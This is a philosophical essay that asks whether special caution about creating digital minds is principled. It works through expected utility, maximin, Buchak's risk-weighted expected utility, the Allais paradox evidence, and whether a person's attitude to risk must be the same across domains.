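# Is special caution about creating digital minds principled or ad hoc?

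## What does it mean to be catastrophe-averse about digital minds only?

A digital mind is a computer-based system that has experiences that can be good or bad for it. A program that only imitates pain does not qualify. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds are possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create one by 2100, and 20% that this will happen by 2030.

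Some people oppose ever creating digital minds because the lives of those minds might be dreadful, and they treat that possibility as decisive. Yet many of them drive cars, have children, or welcome other acts of creation, accepting some chance of disaster for the likely benefits. We can call this combination the selective position. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. In *Digital Antinatalism*, Woolfe describes the digital version as a selective form of this view, since a person can hold it about machines and reject it about humans and other animals. Woolfe is unsure whether the combination is sound. In Woolfe's account, creating digital minds differs from having children in the degree of risk and harm involved, which leaves open where to draw the line.

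Suppose that a created life, whether a human child's or a digital mind's, has a 90% chance of going well, with a value of +20, and a 10% chance of going terribly, with a value of −100. Not creating it has a value of 0. These numbers are invented and may be inaccurate for both. But if they are the same for both, someone who is catastrophe-averse only about digital minds, and so would create the child but not the digital mind, needs a reason other than these probabilities and values.

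### Three ways to value the gamble

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = +8, which is greater than 0, so a person who goes by expected value creates the life. The theory behind this rule is expected utility theory, where "utility" means how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing well given one's aims.

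A catastrophe-averse decision rule gives the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does. Maximin, the extreme case, ranks options by their worst possible outcome and ignores probabilities. The worst outcome of creating is −100 and the worst outcome of not creating is 0, so a person who follows maximin refuses. She would still refuse if the chance of the terrible life fell to one in a million, or if the good life were worth 20,000.

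Between these two lies risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed. Arrange the outcomes from the worst, with utility u₁ and probability p₁, to the best, with utility uₙ and probability pₙ. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains the formula in words. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain from each step up to the next better outcome, with each gain weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r determines how much a chance p of doing better counts. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², a chance of doing better counts for less than its probability,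 and Buchak calls the person "risk-avoidant".

In the running example, the worst outcome is −100, and there is a 90% chance of doing 120 better. With r(p) = p², that chance gets a weight of 0.81, so the value of creating the life is −100 + 0.81 × 120 = −2.8. This is below 0, so the person refuses. Squaring gives the 10% chance of the terrible life a weight of 19%. A risk-avoidant person would still create the life if their r(0.9) were above 5/6, or about 0.83. With the milder function r(p) = p^1.5, for example, the value is about +2.5.

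The squared function, r(p) = p², is a standard textbook choice that nobody designed for digital minds. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) applies it to a person with a dull, safe job worth 4 who could join a start-up instead. The start-up's possible outcomes are worth between 1 and 7, and its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would narrowly prefer it. Under the squared function, the start-up is worth only 3.10, so the person keeps the job. Someone who wants to use that function for digital minds should therefore expect it to change her decisions in the rest of her life too, unless she can explain why it applies only to digital minds.

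It is easy to count the badness of the terrible life twice, because the −100 already includes all of it. Mogensen distinguishes risk avoidance from ordinary risk aversion, which orthodox theory explains only by a good being worth less the more of it one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Similarly, a person who thinks −100 is too mild for a life of torment should change the number. The risk function is for someone who accepts −100 and still wants a one-in-ten chance of it to be weighted at more than a tenth.

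Buchak treats maximin as the limit of risk avoidance, where benefits that arise in only some states get no weight. But as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the standard theory requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing. Maximin needs an r that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 and then jumps. A person who accepts that jump gives up the idea that improving any possible outcome has some value. So "the worst case decides" can mean maximin, which is the literal reading, or strong risk avoidance that still gives better outcomes some weight.

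### Precaution and expected value

People often describe a choice as precautionary when plain expected value already supports it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, use two cases to separate precaution from ordinary expected-value reasoning. Paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected-value reasoning, because the expected loss is 10. Paying 10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 goes beyond it, because the expected loss is only 5. Distinctively precautionary reasoning must sometimes require giving up expected value to avoid the worst outcome, as in the second case. The squared risk function values the 1% chance of losing 500 at −9.95, so a person who uses it would pay 9.95 but not 10. Under maximin, she would pay anything less than 500.

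By this test, refusing to create the life in the running example is real precaution. It costs 8 units of expected value.

Much worry about digital minds may not require catastrophe aversion. The philosopher Jonathan Birch opens a book on sentience with the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and left her intubated without sedation for months. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that expected utility can explain what went wrong: even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by the suffering if she was, would seem to outweigh the drawbacks of sedating her. Someone who opposes a particular digital-minds project because the risk is high and the benefit slight may be reasoning the same way. If so, she doesn't need to defend a special rule for digital minds.

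An appeal to precaution also leaves open which error to avoid. In Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a person who most fears causing pain to fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence, while a person who most fears harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish will wait for stronger evidence, and both can claim to be cautious. With digital minds, the obvious error is creating a life of torment, but one could also dread failing to create great happiness, which is close to the thought behind what Woolfe calls digital pronatalism. In the running example, maximin and risk-weighted expected utility favour refusal only because −100 is lower than the value of not creating.

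That value, 0, is an assumption. It treats the absence of a life as neither good nor bad for anyone, and it leaves out effects on parents, builders and everyone else. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, notes that antinatalists commonly argue that non-existence is always better than existence. Anyone who believes this will deny that the good life is 20 units better than no life. Vance instead grants that a life may be worth living overall, but holds that the high risk of severe harm makes it not worth starting. The verdicts in the example would change if the value of not creating moved far enough from 0. Above 8, expected value would favour refusal too. Below −2.8, say because a missed good life is a real loss, even the squared risk function would favour creation.

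### Three charges

Critics who call the selective position inconsistent may have any of three complaints in mind, and the replies to them differ.

The most severe charge is logical incoherence, meaning that the person's preferences cannot all belong to one ranking. If a gamble consists only of values and probabilities, then the child and the digital mind in the example are the same gamble, and nobody can coherently rank it both above and below 0. She can escape by insisting that a terrible life for a child and a terrible life for a digital mind are different outcomes. Defenders of expected utility use the same device for other awkward preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worry that it makes the constraints of decision theory trivial. If a person may redescribe outcomes whenever a conflict appears, almost any set of choices satisfies those constraints.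 Incoherence is therefore hard to prove, and avoiding it is no great achievement. Buchak makes a similar point about someone who never drives because the risk of an accident seems too great. Her choices are coherent, but most people would think her unreasonable.

A second complaint, which applies even if the person's preferences are consistent, is that the selective position treats two cases differently without a relevant difference between them. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) concludes that each of three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI would, if applied consistently, make having children morally problematic at best. To answer this complaint, a defender of the selective position has to identify the feature of a choice that triggers the stricter rule and show that the exempted cases lack it. If they have it too, the exception is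 ad hoc.

Lang, who defends the selective position under the name "anti-AI-natalism", argues that parents can reasonably expect their child to later endorse having been created, without being deluded about it, while the makers of a sentient AI cannot. Whether or not this is true, it is the right kind of answer, because that expectation could in principle be missing in a human case or present in a digital one. The objection therefore doesn't rest merely on the minds being digital.

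The remaining complaint is that the person may have decided against digital minds first and then looked for a rule that gives that verdict. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar suspicion in a neighbouring debate. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans stand just above a threshold of moral status that gives them priority over every other animal, while denying that any engineered system could cross a further threshold and gain priority over humans. The running example shows how easily a rule can be chosen to fit a verdict. The life is worth about +0.3 with r(p) = p^1.7 and about −0.7 with r(p) = p^1.8. Hardly anyone knows her own attitude to risk well enough to tell those functions apart, so a person who wants to refuse can sincerely settle on 1.8. Her motive does not make the rule false, but it does make the verdict on digital minds poor evidence for the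 rule.

### A different rule, or different facts

A person can accept creating a child but oppose creating a digital mind under the same decision rule, if she thinks the chances or the stakes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. Only the norm is the decision rule, while the utilities and probabilities describe the case at hand and can differ from one case to another.

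The table keeps the values +20 and −100 and changes only the chance of the terrible life. Not creating stays at 0.

| Chance of the terrible life | Expected value | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14 | +8.3 | −100 |
| 10% | +8 | −2.8 | −100 |
| 20% | −4 | −23.2 | −100 |

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% for a child and 20% for a digital mind. If she goes by expected value, she has the child and refuses to create the digital mind, applying the same rule to both. With figures of 5% and 10%, the squared risk function gives the same two verdicts, also as a single rule. Maximin rules out both at any of these figures. Under either of the first two rules, the dispute is about her figures, and she needs evidence for them. Someone who accepts equal figures but uses a different rule for each case must instead identify what triggers the change of rule.

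The facts could differ for digital minds, and *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on the subject, relays several reasons to think so from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Digital minds could multiply fast enough to outnumber humans within a fairly short time, and because electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons, one of them might live through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. But scale alone does not change the conclusion. Multiplying both outcomes by 1,000 makes the expected value +8,000 and the risk-weighted value −2,800, so both signs stay the same. For the conclusion to change, the bad outcome has to become more likely or grow more than the good one does. If the terrible life falls to −200 while the good life stays at +20, the expected value drops to −2.

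Doubt about whether a system has experiences is another factual difference, and it can reverse a decision. Under the milder function r(p) = p^1.5, the original gamble is worth about +2.5. Suppose the builders see only an even chance that their system will have experiences, and that a system without any counts as 0. The chances of a terrible life and a good one halve to 5% and 45%, and the expected value halves to +4, but the risk-weighted value falls to about −1.4. So a person with one moderate risk function could have the child and refuse to build the system, even though she thinks that the system, if it had experiences, would have the same prospects as the child. A critic may say that this counts against the function, since an even chance that nothing happens has turned an acceptable gamble into an unacceptable one. Expected utility theory rules out such reversals, but it also rules out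 the Allais pattern, a common pair of choices between lotteries that is the best-known evidence that sensible people do not always weigh risks by expected utility.

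## Does the Allais evidence show that strong risk aversion is rational?

The economist Maurice Allais published his pair of choices in 1953. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight when thinking about digital minds can point to the way many people answer these choices. She may argue that if sensible people weigh risks this way when money is at stake, it isn't irrational. Her argument depends on how much extra weight the answers support, and on whether the people who give them are making a mistake.

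Mogensen sets out the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| B | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1M | $1M |

In the Allais pattern, a person chooses B over A and then C over D. Many people choose B because it guarantees $1 million, while A offers a 10% chance of $5 million but also a 1% chance of nothing. They will probably win nothing with either C or D, so they choose C, accepting one more percentage point of risk for a prize five times as large.

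### Why no utility function fits

Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers B to A, then

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If she also prefers C to D, then

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other. Buchak gives this proof in *Risk and Tradeoffs* and points out that it assumes nothing about the person's psychology. Even if the person values her second million far less than her first, no utility function will fit both choices.

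Risk-weighted expected utility, which adjusts the probabilities of doing better than the worst outcome, can fit the Allais preferences. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) works through Buchak's example, which uses utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the risk function r(p) = p². B is worth 1. A is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, because the person has a 99% chance of getting at least the first million and a 10% chance of getting the larger prize. C is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and D is worth 0.11² = 0.0121. The person therefore prefers B to A and C to D.

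Buchak shows that the Allais pattern requires the step from a 99% chance to certainty to add more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Under the squared function, the first step adds 0.0199 and the second adds only 0.0021. Every strictly convex risk function meets this condition, including those that are only slightly convex. With r(p) = p^1.5, for example, a person shows the pattern if $5 million is worth between about 1.15 and 1.47 times as much to her as $1 million.

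In the running example, a person with the milder function creates the life and a person with the squared function refuses, yet both can make Allais's choices. So even if those choices are rational, they support only some extra weight on the worst outcome, which may not be enough to justify refusing.

### How often people choose this way

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used hypothetical prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, estimated from the published totals that about 59% of 75 subjects showed the Allais pattern, while the other 41% chose consistently with expected utility. The estimate is rough because those totals are slightly inconsistent.

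Blavatskyy and colleagues gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. The description of the lotteries greatly affects the results. When John Conlisk (1989) offered 236 people the standard lotteries with hypothetical millions, 44% showed the Allais pattern and 7% showed the reverse, choosing A and D. When he presented the same lotteries to 212 people as a sequence of stages, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% showed the reverse.

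The size of the prizes matters too. In a representative Dutch sample, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) found the pattern in 34% of participants with hypothetical millions, but only 19% with small real prizes. Among their students, 7% showed it with small real prizes. Experience may also play a part. John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found the pattern in 43% of students and 13% of professional traders, though they tested only 30 students and 54 traders.

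Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the reversed pattern tends to be more common than the Allais pattern when the risky lottery splits its extra probability evenly between the best and worst prizes. Allais had put ten times as much on the best. In one experiment with an even split, 56% of 155 subjects showed the reversed pattern and 3% the Allais pattern. No convex risk function can produce the reversed pattern, because it would require a step in the middle of the probability scale to count for more than the step to certainty. So if common choices were enough to show that an attitude to risk is rational, these experiments would show that an attitude that conflicts with risk avoidance is rational. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found that this effect, the other best-known violation of expected utility, also depends on experimental design.

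A defender of risk avoidance can answer that the Allais pattern is common when the prizes are large, and that creating digital minds is a high-stakes choice. Blavatskyy and colleagues agree that, if large payoffs do bring out the pattern, people are more likely to show it in rare, high-stakes choices. But the experiments with millions of dollars were hypothetical, because nobody could afford to pay the winners. The evidence is therefore least reliable for the choices most like creating digital minds.

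### Do people stand by their choices?

A very common choice could still be a mistake. One way to check is to explain the principle people have broken and see whether they change their minds. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) did this with the Allais problem, giving subjects arguments for and against the principle, and many still rejected it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a more elaborate test with prizes of up to $30. They first offered subjects rules that would each make some choices for them. Six were standard axioms of choice, including independence, which the Allais pattern violates. Independence says that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both. About 85% of subjects wanted the axioms to choose for them, while only about 10% wanted rules designed as the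 axioms' opposites, so subjects weren't simply accepting every rule.

The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When subjects broke an axiom they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change either decision, both, or neither. Subjects changed the lottery choice to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

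These figures support Savage more than Allais, but they pool six axioms, some of which have little to do with risk. Someone may revise her choices to satisfy transitivity, which rules out preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and may still see nothing wrong with choosing B and C. In an online experiment on independence alone, Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. They treat this result as only suggestive, but it is some evidence against the assumption that people revise because they have started to think more clearly.

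A newer experiment points the other way. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's test with four axioms. Under one of them, branch independence, replacing an outcome that two lotteries share with another shared outcome should not change anyone's preference between them. This is the change made to tickets 1–89 in Allais's problem. Support for the axioms ranged from about 40% to above 80%. About a quarter of participants broke an axiom in a way that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. So some people break the axioms by mistake and others on purpose, and the proportions change with the method. To decide whether the deliberate violators are right, we have to look at the arguments.

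### Savage's principle and Buchak's reply

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility theory, at first had Allais's preferences. He then reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". His reason was the sure-thing principle, the principle that we should ignore any circumstances in which two options have the same result. Tickets 1–89 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. Without that column of the table, A is identical to C and B to D, so a person who takes B should take D.

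Buchak thinks this leaves out something a person may reasonably care about. The covered column determines whether B guarantees her a million, and a guarantee is a property of the whole gamble. Buchak's example is Bob, who prefers $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Like the coffee drinker who wanted a guaranteed minimum, he would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first. Under expected utility theory, we have to treat him as if he wouldn't. Buchak thinks a person must settle how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far to trade a secure minimum for a chance of something better. Buchak claims rationality does not dictate a single answer to the last question, just as it does not dictate what anyone should want.

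Her case doesn't depend on Allais alone. She also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 no matter how rich they were. Expected utility theory can explain this refusal by saying that they value extra money less as they get richer. But if that is the reason, they must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious. If people can rationally refuse the small bet while accepting some of the large ones, this explanation of their refusal is wrong.

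The sure-thing principle can look undeniable because it resembles a more basic requirement, to choose an option that is better whatever happens. That requirement doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because neither is better on every ticket. Baccelli and Hartmann show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that two of Savage's axioms strengthen a basic dominance requirement of this kind in different directions. Buchak can keep the basic requirement and reject Savage's stronger version, which seems a fair reply to the charge that the Allais pattern is absurd on its face.

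A better argument against it concerns what happens when the person learns more. Suppose she chooses B and then learns that her ticket is between 90 and 100. She can keep a sure million or switch to A, which now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With the squared function and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A is now worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the sure million, so she would pay a fee to switch. If her ticket is between 1 and 89, she has no reason to switch. By acting on each preference as it arises, she ends up with A minus a fee on some tickets, when she could have had A for free.

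Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of that name, describes two ways to avoid exploitation. The person can make a plan at the start and stick to it, in which case nobody can exploit her. Or she can foresee that the news would make her switch, and give up some utility, as much as 0.0099 units in this example, to avoid hearing it before the draw. Buchak accepts this because the person cannot bind her later self when she chooses. Briggs thinks a theory that endorses such behaviour may permit too much. Having to give up utility to avoid free and relevant information does seem a real drawback, though a person who can keep to her plans doesn't have to do so.

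### Can expected utility theory absorb the pattern?

Some defenders of expected utility accept Allais's choices but describe the outcomes differently. Someone who chooses A and wins nothing on ticket 100 has thrown away a certain million and might regret it bitterly, whereas winning nothing with C is only bad luck. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. Mogensen traces the suggestion to Howard Raiffa's work in the 1960s.

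Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), give a related explanation that doesn't rely on regret. On their view, a person can value chances themselves as well as the things she might get. Eliminating a 1% chance of getting nothing may then be worth more to her than reducing a 90% chance to 89%, simply because she wants to be free of that risk. They therefore treat attitudes to risk as a kind of desire, while Buchak treats them as separate from both desire and belief.

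Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. If he is right, someone who refuses the gamble in the running example because of her attitude to risk can call herself an expected-utility maximiser, as long as she describes the outcomes in enough detail. She would still need to explain why the risk of a terrible life deserves the weight she gives it.

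Thoma and Weisberg raise a different problem for Buchak. Her theory can give different answers when we divide the same outcomes more finely. She therefore holds that we should apply it to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. At that level B, the sure million, is also a gamble, because the person can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit.

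To represent this, Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the first million dollars adds 1. With the squared function, A was then worth about 0.900 and B about 0.887, while C was still worth more than D. The person now chose A and C, as an expected-utility maximiser could. Replacing the exponent 2 with others from 1 to 10 didn't restore the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did restore it. But a curve that narrow requires her to be practically certain that the rest of her life won't fall short of what she expects by as much as a million dollars would improve it. Thoma and Weisberg admit that other risk functions or more realistic models might do better.

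The running example has the same weakness. The squared function values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it, so we can calculate the effect of adding other uncertainties. Suppose that the value of everything else the person cares about follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 units, whether or not she creates the life. Creating it now adds about 2 units of risk-weighted value, although the same life considered alone was worth −2.8 and her attitude to risk hasn't changed. Thoma and Weisberg report that Buchak herself notes that, on some plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend much the same choices when such other uncertainties are included. A person who wants to refuse to create the life to avoid risk therefore needs a reason to consider it separately from everything else.

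I find Buchak's basic claim more plausible than Savage's.

Bob understands his options and wants a guarantee, and it is hard to say what mistake he is making. But this supports only the claim that his preference is rationally permissible. On Buchak's view, someone who values the coin flip at its average is just as rational, so a risk-avoidant opponent of digital minds cannot use the Allais pattern to show that people who would accept the gamble are irrational.

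### From extra weight to maximin

The Allais pattern is far from enough to justify maximin, the rule that ranks gambles by their worst outcomes. Maximin ranks B above A, since the worst outcome of B is $1 million and the worst outcome of A is nothing. But C and D have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, while people with the Allais pattern prefer C. Breaking the tie by comparing the tickets in order from worst to best would favor D, because the first 89 pay nothing under either gamble and the next pays nothing under C but $1 million under D. People with the Allais pattern instead accept a higher chance of getting nothing in return for a chance at a better prize.

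Maximin also gives the worst outcome far more weight. If that outcome has a 1% chance, a risk function r gives it a weight of 1 − r(0.99), which is about 2% when r(p) = p², while maximin gives it a weight of 100%.

Buchak suggests a rough limit to how risk-avoidant a person can reasonably be. Mogensen reports her view that someone may care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. This corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6, which fixes only one point on the function. If we assume a power function, the exponent is about 2.58 and a 1% worst case gets a weight of about 2.6%.

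The table shows how high the chance of a terrible life could be under each of these rules before the person refuses, using the running example's values of +20 and −100.

| Rule | Weight on a 1% worst case | Refuses if the chance of a terrible life is above |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1% | 16.7% |
| r(p) = p^1.5 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| r(p) = p² | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Power function with r(0.5) = 1/6 | 2.6% | 6.8% |
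| Maximin | 100% | 0% |

Even at Buchak's limit, then, the person would create the life if its chance of going terribly were 5%. A power function multiplies a small chance of a terrible outcome by roughly the function's exponent, so the squared function weights a one-in-a-million risk as about two in a million. If two people's estimates of the chance of a terrible digital life differ tenfold, that difference will usually matter more than the difference in their attitudes to risk.

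This result depends partly on the assumption of a power function. A function that followed r(p) = p/3 up to p = 0.99 and then rose steeply to 1 would also satisfy r(0.5) = 1/6, but it would give a 1% worst case a weight of 67%. A person who used it would prefer a sure $34 to a 99% chance of $100, even if she valued every dollar equally. Buchak's limit alone does not rule out this preference, but few people would think it reasonable, and the Allais pattern gives it no particular support.

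Thoma and Weisberg already consider the squared function quite extreme, because a person who used it would reject a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299. At Buchak's limit, she would reject the flip even if she stood to win $499. Under maximin, she would reject it however large the prize, and she would be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of the terrible life, since the worst outcome is the same.

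Allais's lotteries also differ from the creation of a digital mind because the subjects were choosing for themselves, the stakes were money, and the worst outcome was winning nothing. People behave differently when they stand to lose. Stefánsson and Bradley cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people tend to avoid risk when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely. Someone's choice of B over A shows how she feels about missing out on a million dollars, but it doesn't settle whether she must feel the same way about a chance of torment.

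## Must a person's attitude to risk be the same in every domain?

Even if Buchak is right that risk avoidance can be rational, her theory doesn't justify being risk-avoidant only about digital minds. It gives each person a single risk function for all their choices, and that function takes only a probability as input. What a gamble is about matters only through the utilities and probabilities of its outcomes. In the running example these are the same for the child and the digital mind, so under her theory a person must create both or neither.

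By the central theorem in Buchak's paper, anyone whose preferences satisfy her seven axioms has exactly one risk function. Someone who uses one function for children and another for digital minds must therefore break at least one axiom. Whether they are irrational depends on which axiom they break and how good the case for that axiom is.

### Armendt's challenge

In *On Risk and Rationality* (2014), the philosopher Brad Armendt asks why a rational person should have to use the same risk function everywhere. He compares theories of choice to imaginary traffic laws. Ohio requires drivers to obey the posted speed limit. California lets them deviate from it in many ways, but each driver must deviate the same way every time. Nevada requires only that they take the limit into account in a way that suits the occasion. Expected utility theory is like Ohio's law, and Buchak's theory is like California's.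 California's law is more lenient, but why should a driver who goes 10% over the limit on an empty highway have to do the same outside a school?

Expected utility theory also requires a uniform attitude to risk, and Armendt grants that this can make the question seem unfair to Buchak. But a defender of expected utility can easily explain the requirement, because she thinks r(p) = p is the correct weighting in every case. Buchak thinks many weightings are permissible, so she needs a separate reason why a person must choose one and keep to it.

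Armendt illustrates the problem with two gambles. G1 gives a person +10 units of utility with probability p and −10 otherwise. G2 has the same probabilities, but its payoffs are plus and minus one billion. He suggests thinking of +10 as an unexpected $100 and minus one billion as something like slow death by torture. Because the payoffs are in utility, they already include how much worse torture is than a small loss. Buchak's theory requires the person to weight the probabilities the same way in both gambles. With the squared function, she prefers taking either gamble to declining it if p is above about 71%. At 75%, G1 is worth +1.25 and G2 is worth +125 million, so if she takes G1 she must also accept a one-in-four chance of the torture. Armendt asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about G2.

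Buchak points out that a person may care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its guaranteed minimum. That doesn't settle whether the person's attitude to risk must be the same in every domain. Armendt notes that a "regional" attitude, which differs between parts of a person's life, might work just as well. A person can consider each gamble as a whole and still give the minimum more weight in some gambles than in others.

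Armendt also reports an answer from Buchak's book. Buchak's first axiom, comparability, requires that a person be able to rank any two gambles. If someone can rank gambles from different domains on one scale, Buchak asks, why would they follow different norms in each domain? Armendt replies that comparability doesn't seem to be the only source of the single function, although weakening it may well undermine that function. He adds that a norm permitting different sensitivity to risk in different regions isn't obviously several norms.

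Both replies seem right. A person who values the child at +8 and the digital mind at −2.8 has used two functions, but she can still put both gambles in one ranking. And "be more cautious when the worst outcome is more terrible" is a single norm, even though it recommends different weights for G1 and G2. But neither reply shows that a person may vary her attitude however she likes.

### A biological person and an emulation

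An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that person thinks and behaves. Suppose an emulation would certainly have experiences, and someone can create either a biological person or an emulation of that person. Whichever she creates, one draw from 100 numbered tickets determines how the life goes. Tickets 1–10 bring a terrible life, worth −100, and the other 90 bring a good life, worth +20. She accepts the gamble for the biological person, where she uses the risk function r(p) = p and gets +8, but refuses it for the emulation, where she uses r(p) = p² and gets −2.8.

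This breaks state-wise dominance, which says that if one option is at least as good as another however things turn out, a person should like it at least as much. Buchak keeps this basic requirement even though she rejects Savage's sure-thing principle. The two lives are equally good on every ticket, so the person should be indifferent between the two gambles. Suppose the emulation's life is now one unit better on every ticket, so that its outcomes are +21 and −99. The person values this gamble at −1.8 and still refuses it, yet accepts the biological gamble, which is worse on every ticket.

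An attitude to risk can hardly justify this, because the comparison between the two beings involves no risk. The person knows that the emulation's life would be one unit better.

She could reply that the two lives aren't equal in value. For this gamble, the squared function gives the same result as expected value with the emulation's terrible life set at −190 and its good life at +18. But if she thinks the same torment is almost twice as bad for an emulation, that is a view about the value of digital lives, and she needs to argue for it.

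She could also refuse to compare biological and digital lives at all. Dominance would then not apply, and Buchak's appeal to comparability would become relevant. But she would have to give up the claim that the two beings have the same prospects, and she could not weigh a harm to one against a benefit to the other.

There is a further difficulty when she doesn't know which being will result. Suppose that a laboratory will flip a fair coin and create the biological person on heads and the emulation on tails. The chance of a terrible life is still 10%. Her two functions don't determine the value of this gamble:

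| How she values the gamble | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p throughout | +8 | Create |
| r(p) = p² throughout | −2.8 | Refuse |
| Each being by its own function, then r(p) = p for the coin | +2.6 | Create |
| Each being by its own function, then r(p) = p² for the coin | −0.1 | Refuse |

If she uses the squared function whenever an emulation might result, a one-in-a-million chance of an emulation lowers the value from +8 to −2.8. If she uses it only when an emulation is certain, a one-in-a-million chance of a biological person raises the value by the same amount. She can avoid these jumps by valuing the beings separately, but then she has to decide which function applies to the coin, and the coin is neither digital nor biological.

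Buchak's rule that the risk function applies to final outcomes also excludes this separate valuation. As she explains in *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017), a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because what it contributes depends on the rest of that larger gamble.

### Sure losses

Critics of risk-weighted expected utility often argue that it lets people turn down a guaranteed profit. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². A bookie offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Considered alone, the bet is worth 9 cents to him, so he declines. A second bookie offers him 50 cents to take the other side of the same bet. Also considered alone, this would cost him 51 cents of risk-weighted value, so he declines again. If he had accepted both,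 the bets would have cancelled out and left him with a sure 40 cents.

Buchak replies that Jacob should not consider each bet on its own. If he knows that the second offer is coming, his best plan is to accept both, so he accepts the first. If he doesn't know, he misses out on free money, but he never knowingly turns it down. This seems a good answer for someone who can foresee the offers and stick to a plan.

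Jacob's trouble doesn't come from varying attitudes to risk, because he uses the same function throughout. The argument that a risk-avoidant person will sometimes pay to avoid information doesn't depend on varying attitudes either. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, thinks that argument casts serious doubt on her theory, but he notes that it may also count against any view that treats the Allais pattern as rational. If these arguments succeed, they therefore count against departures from expected utility in general.

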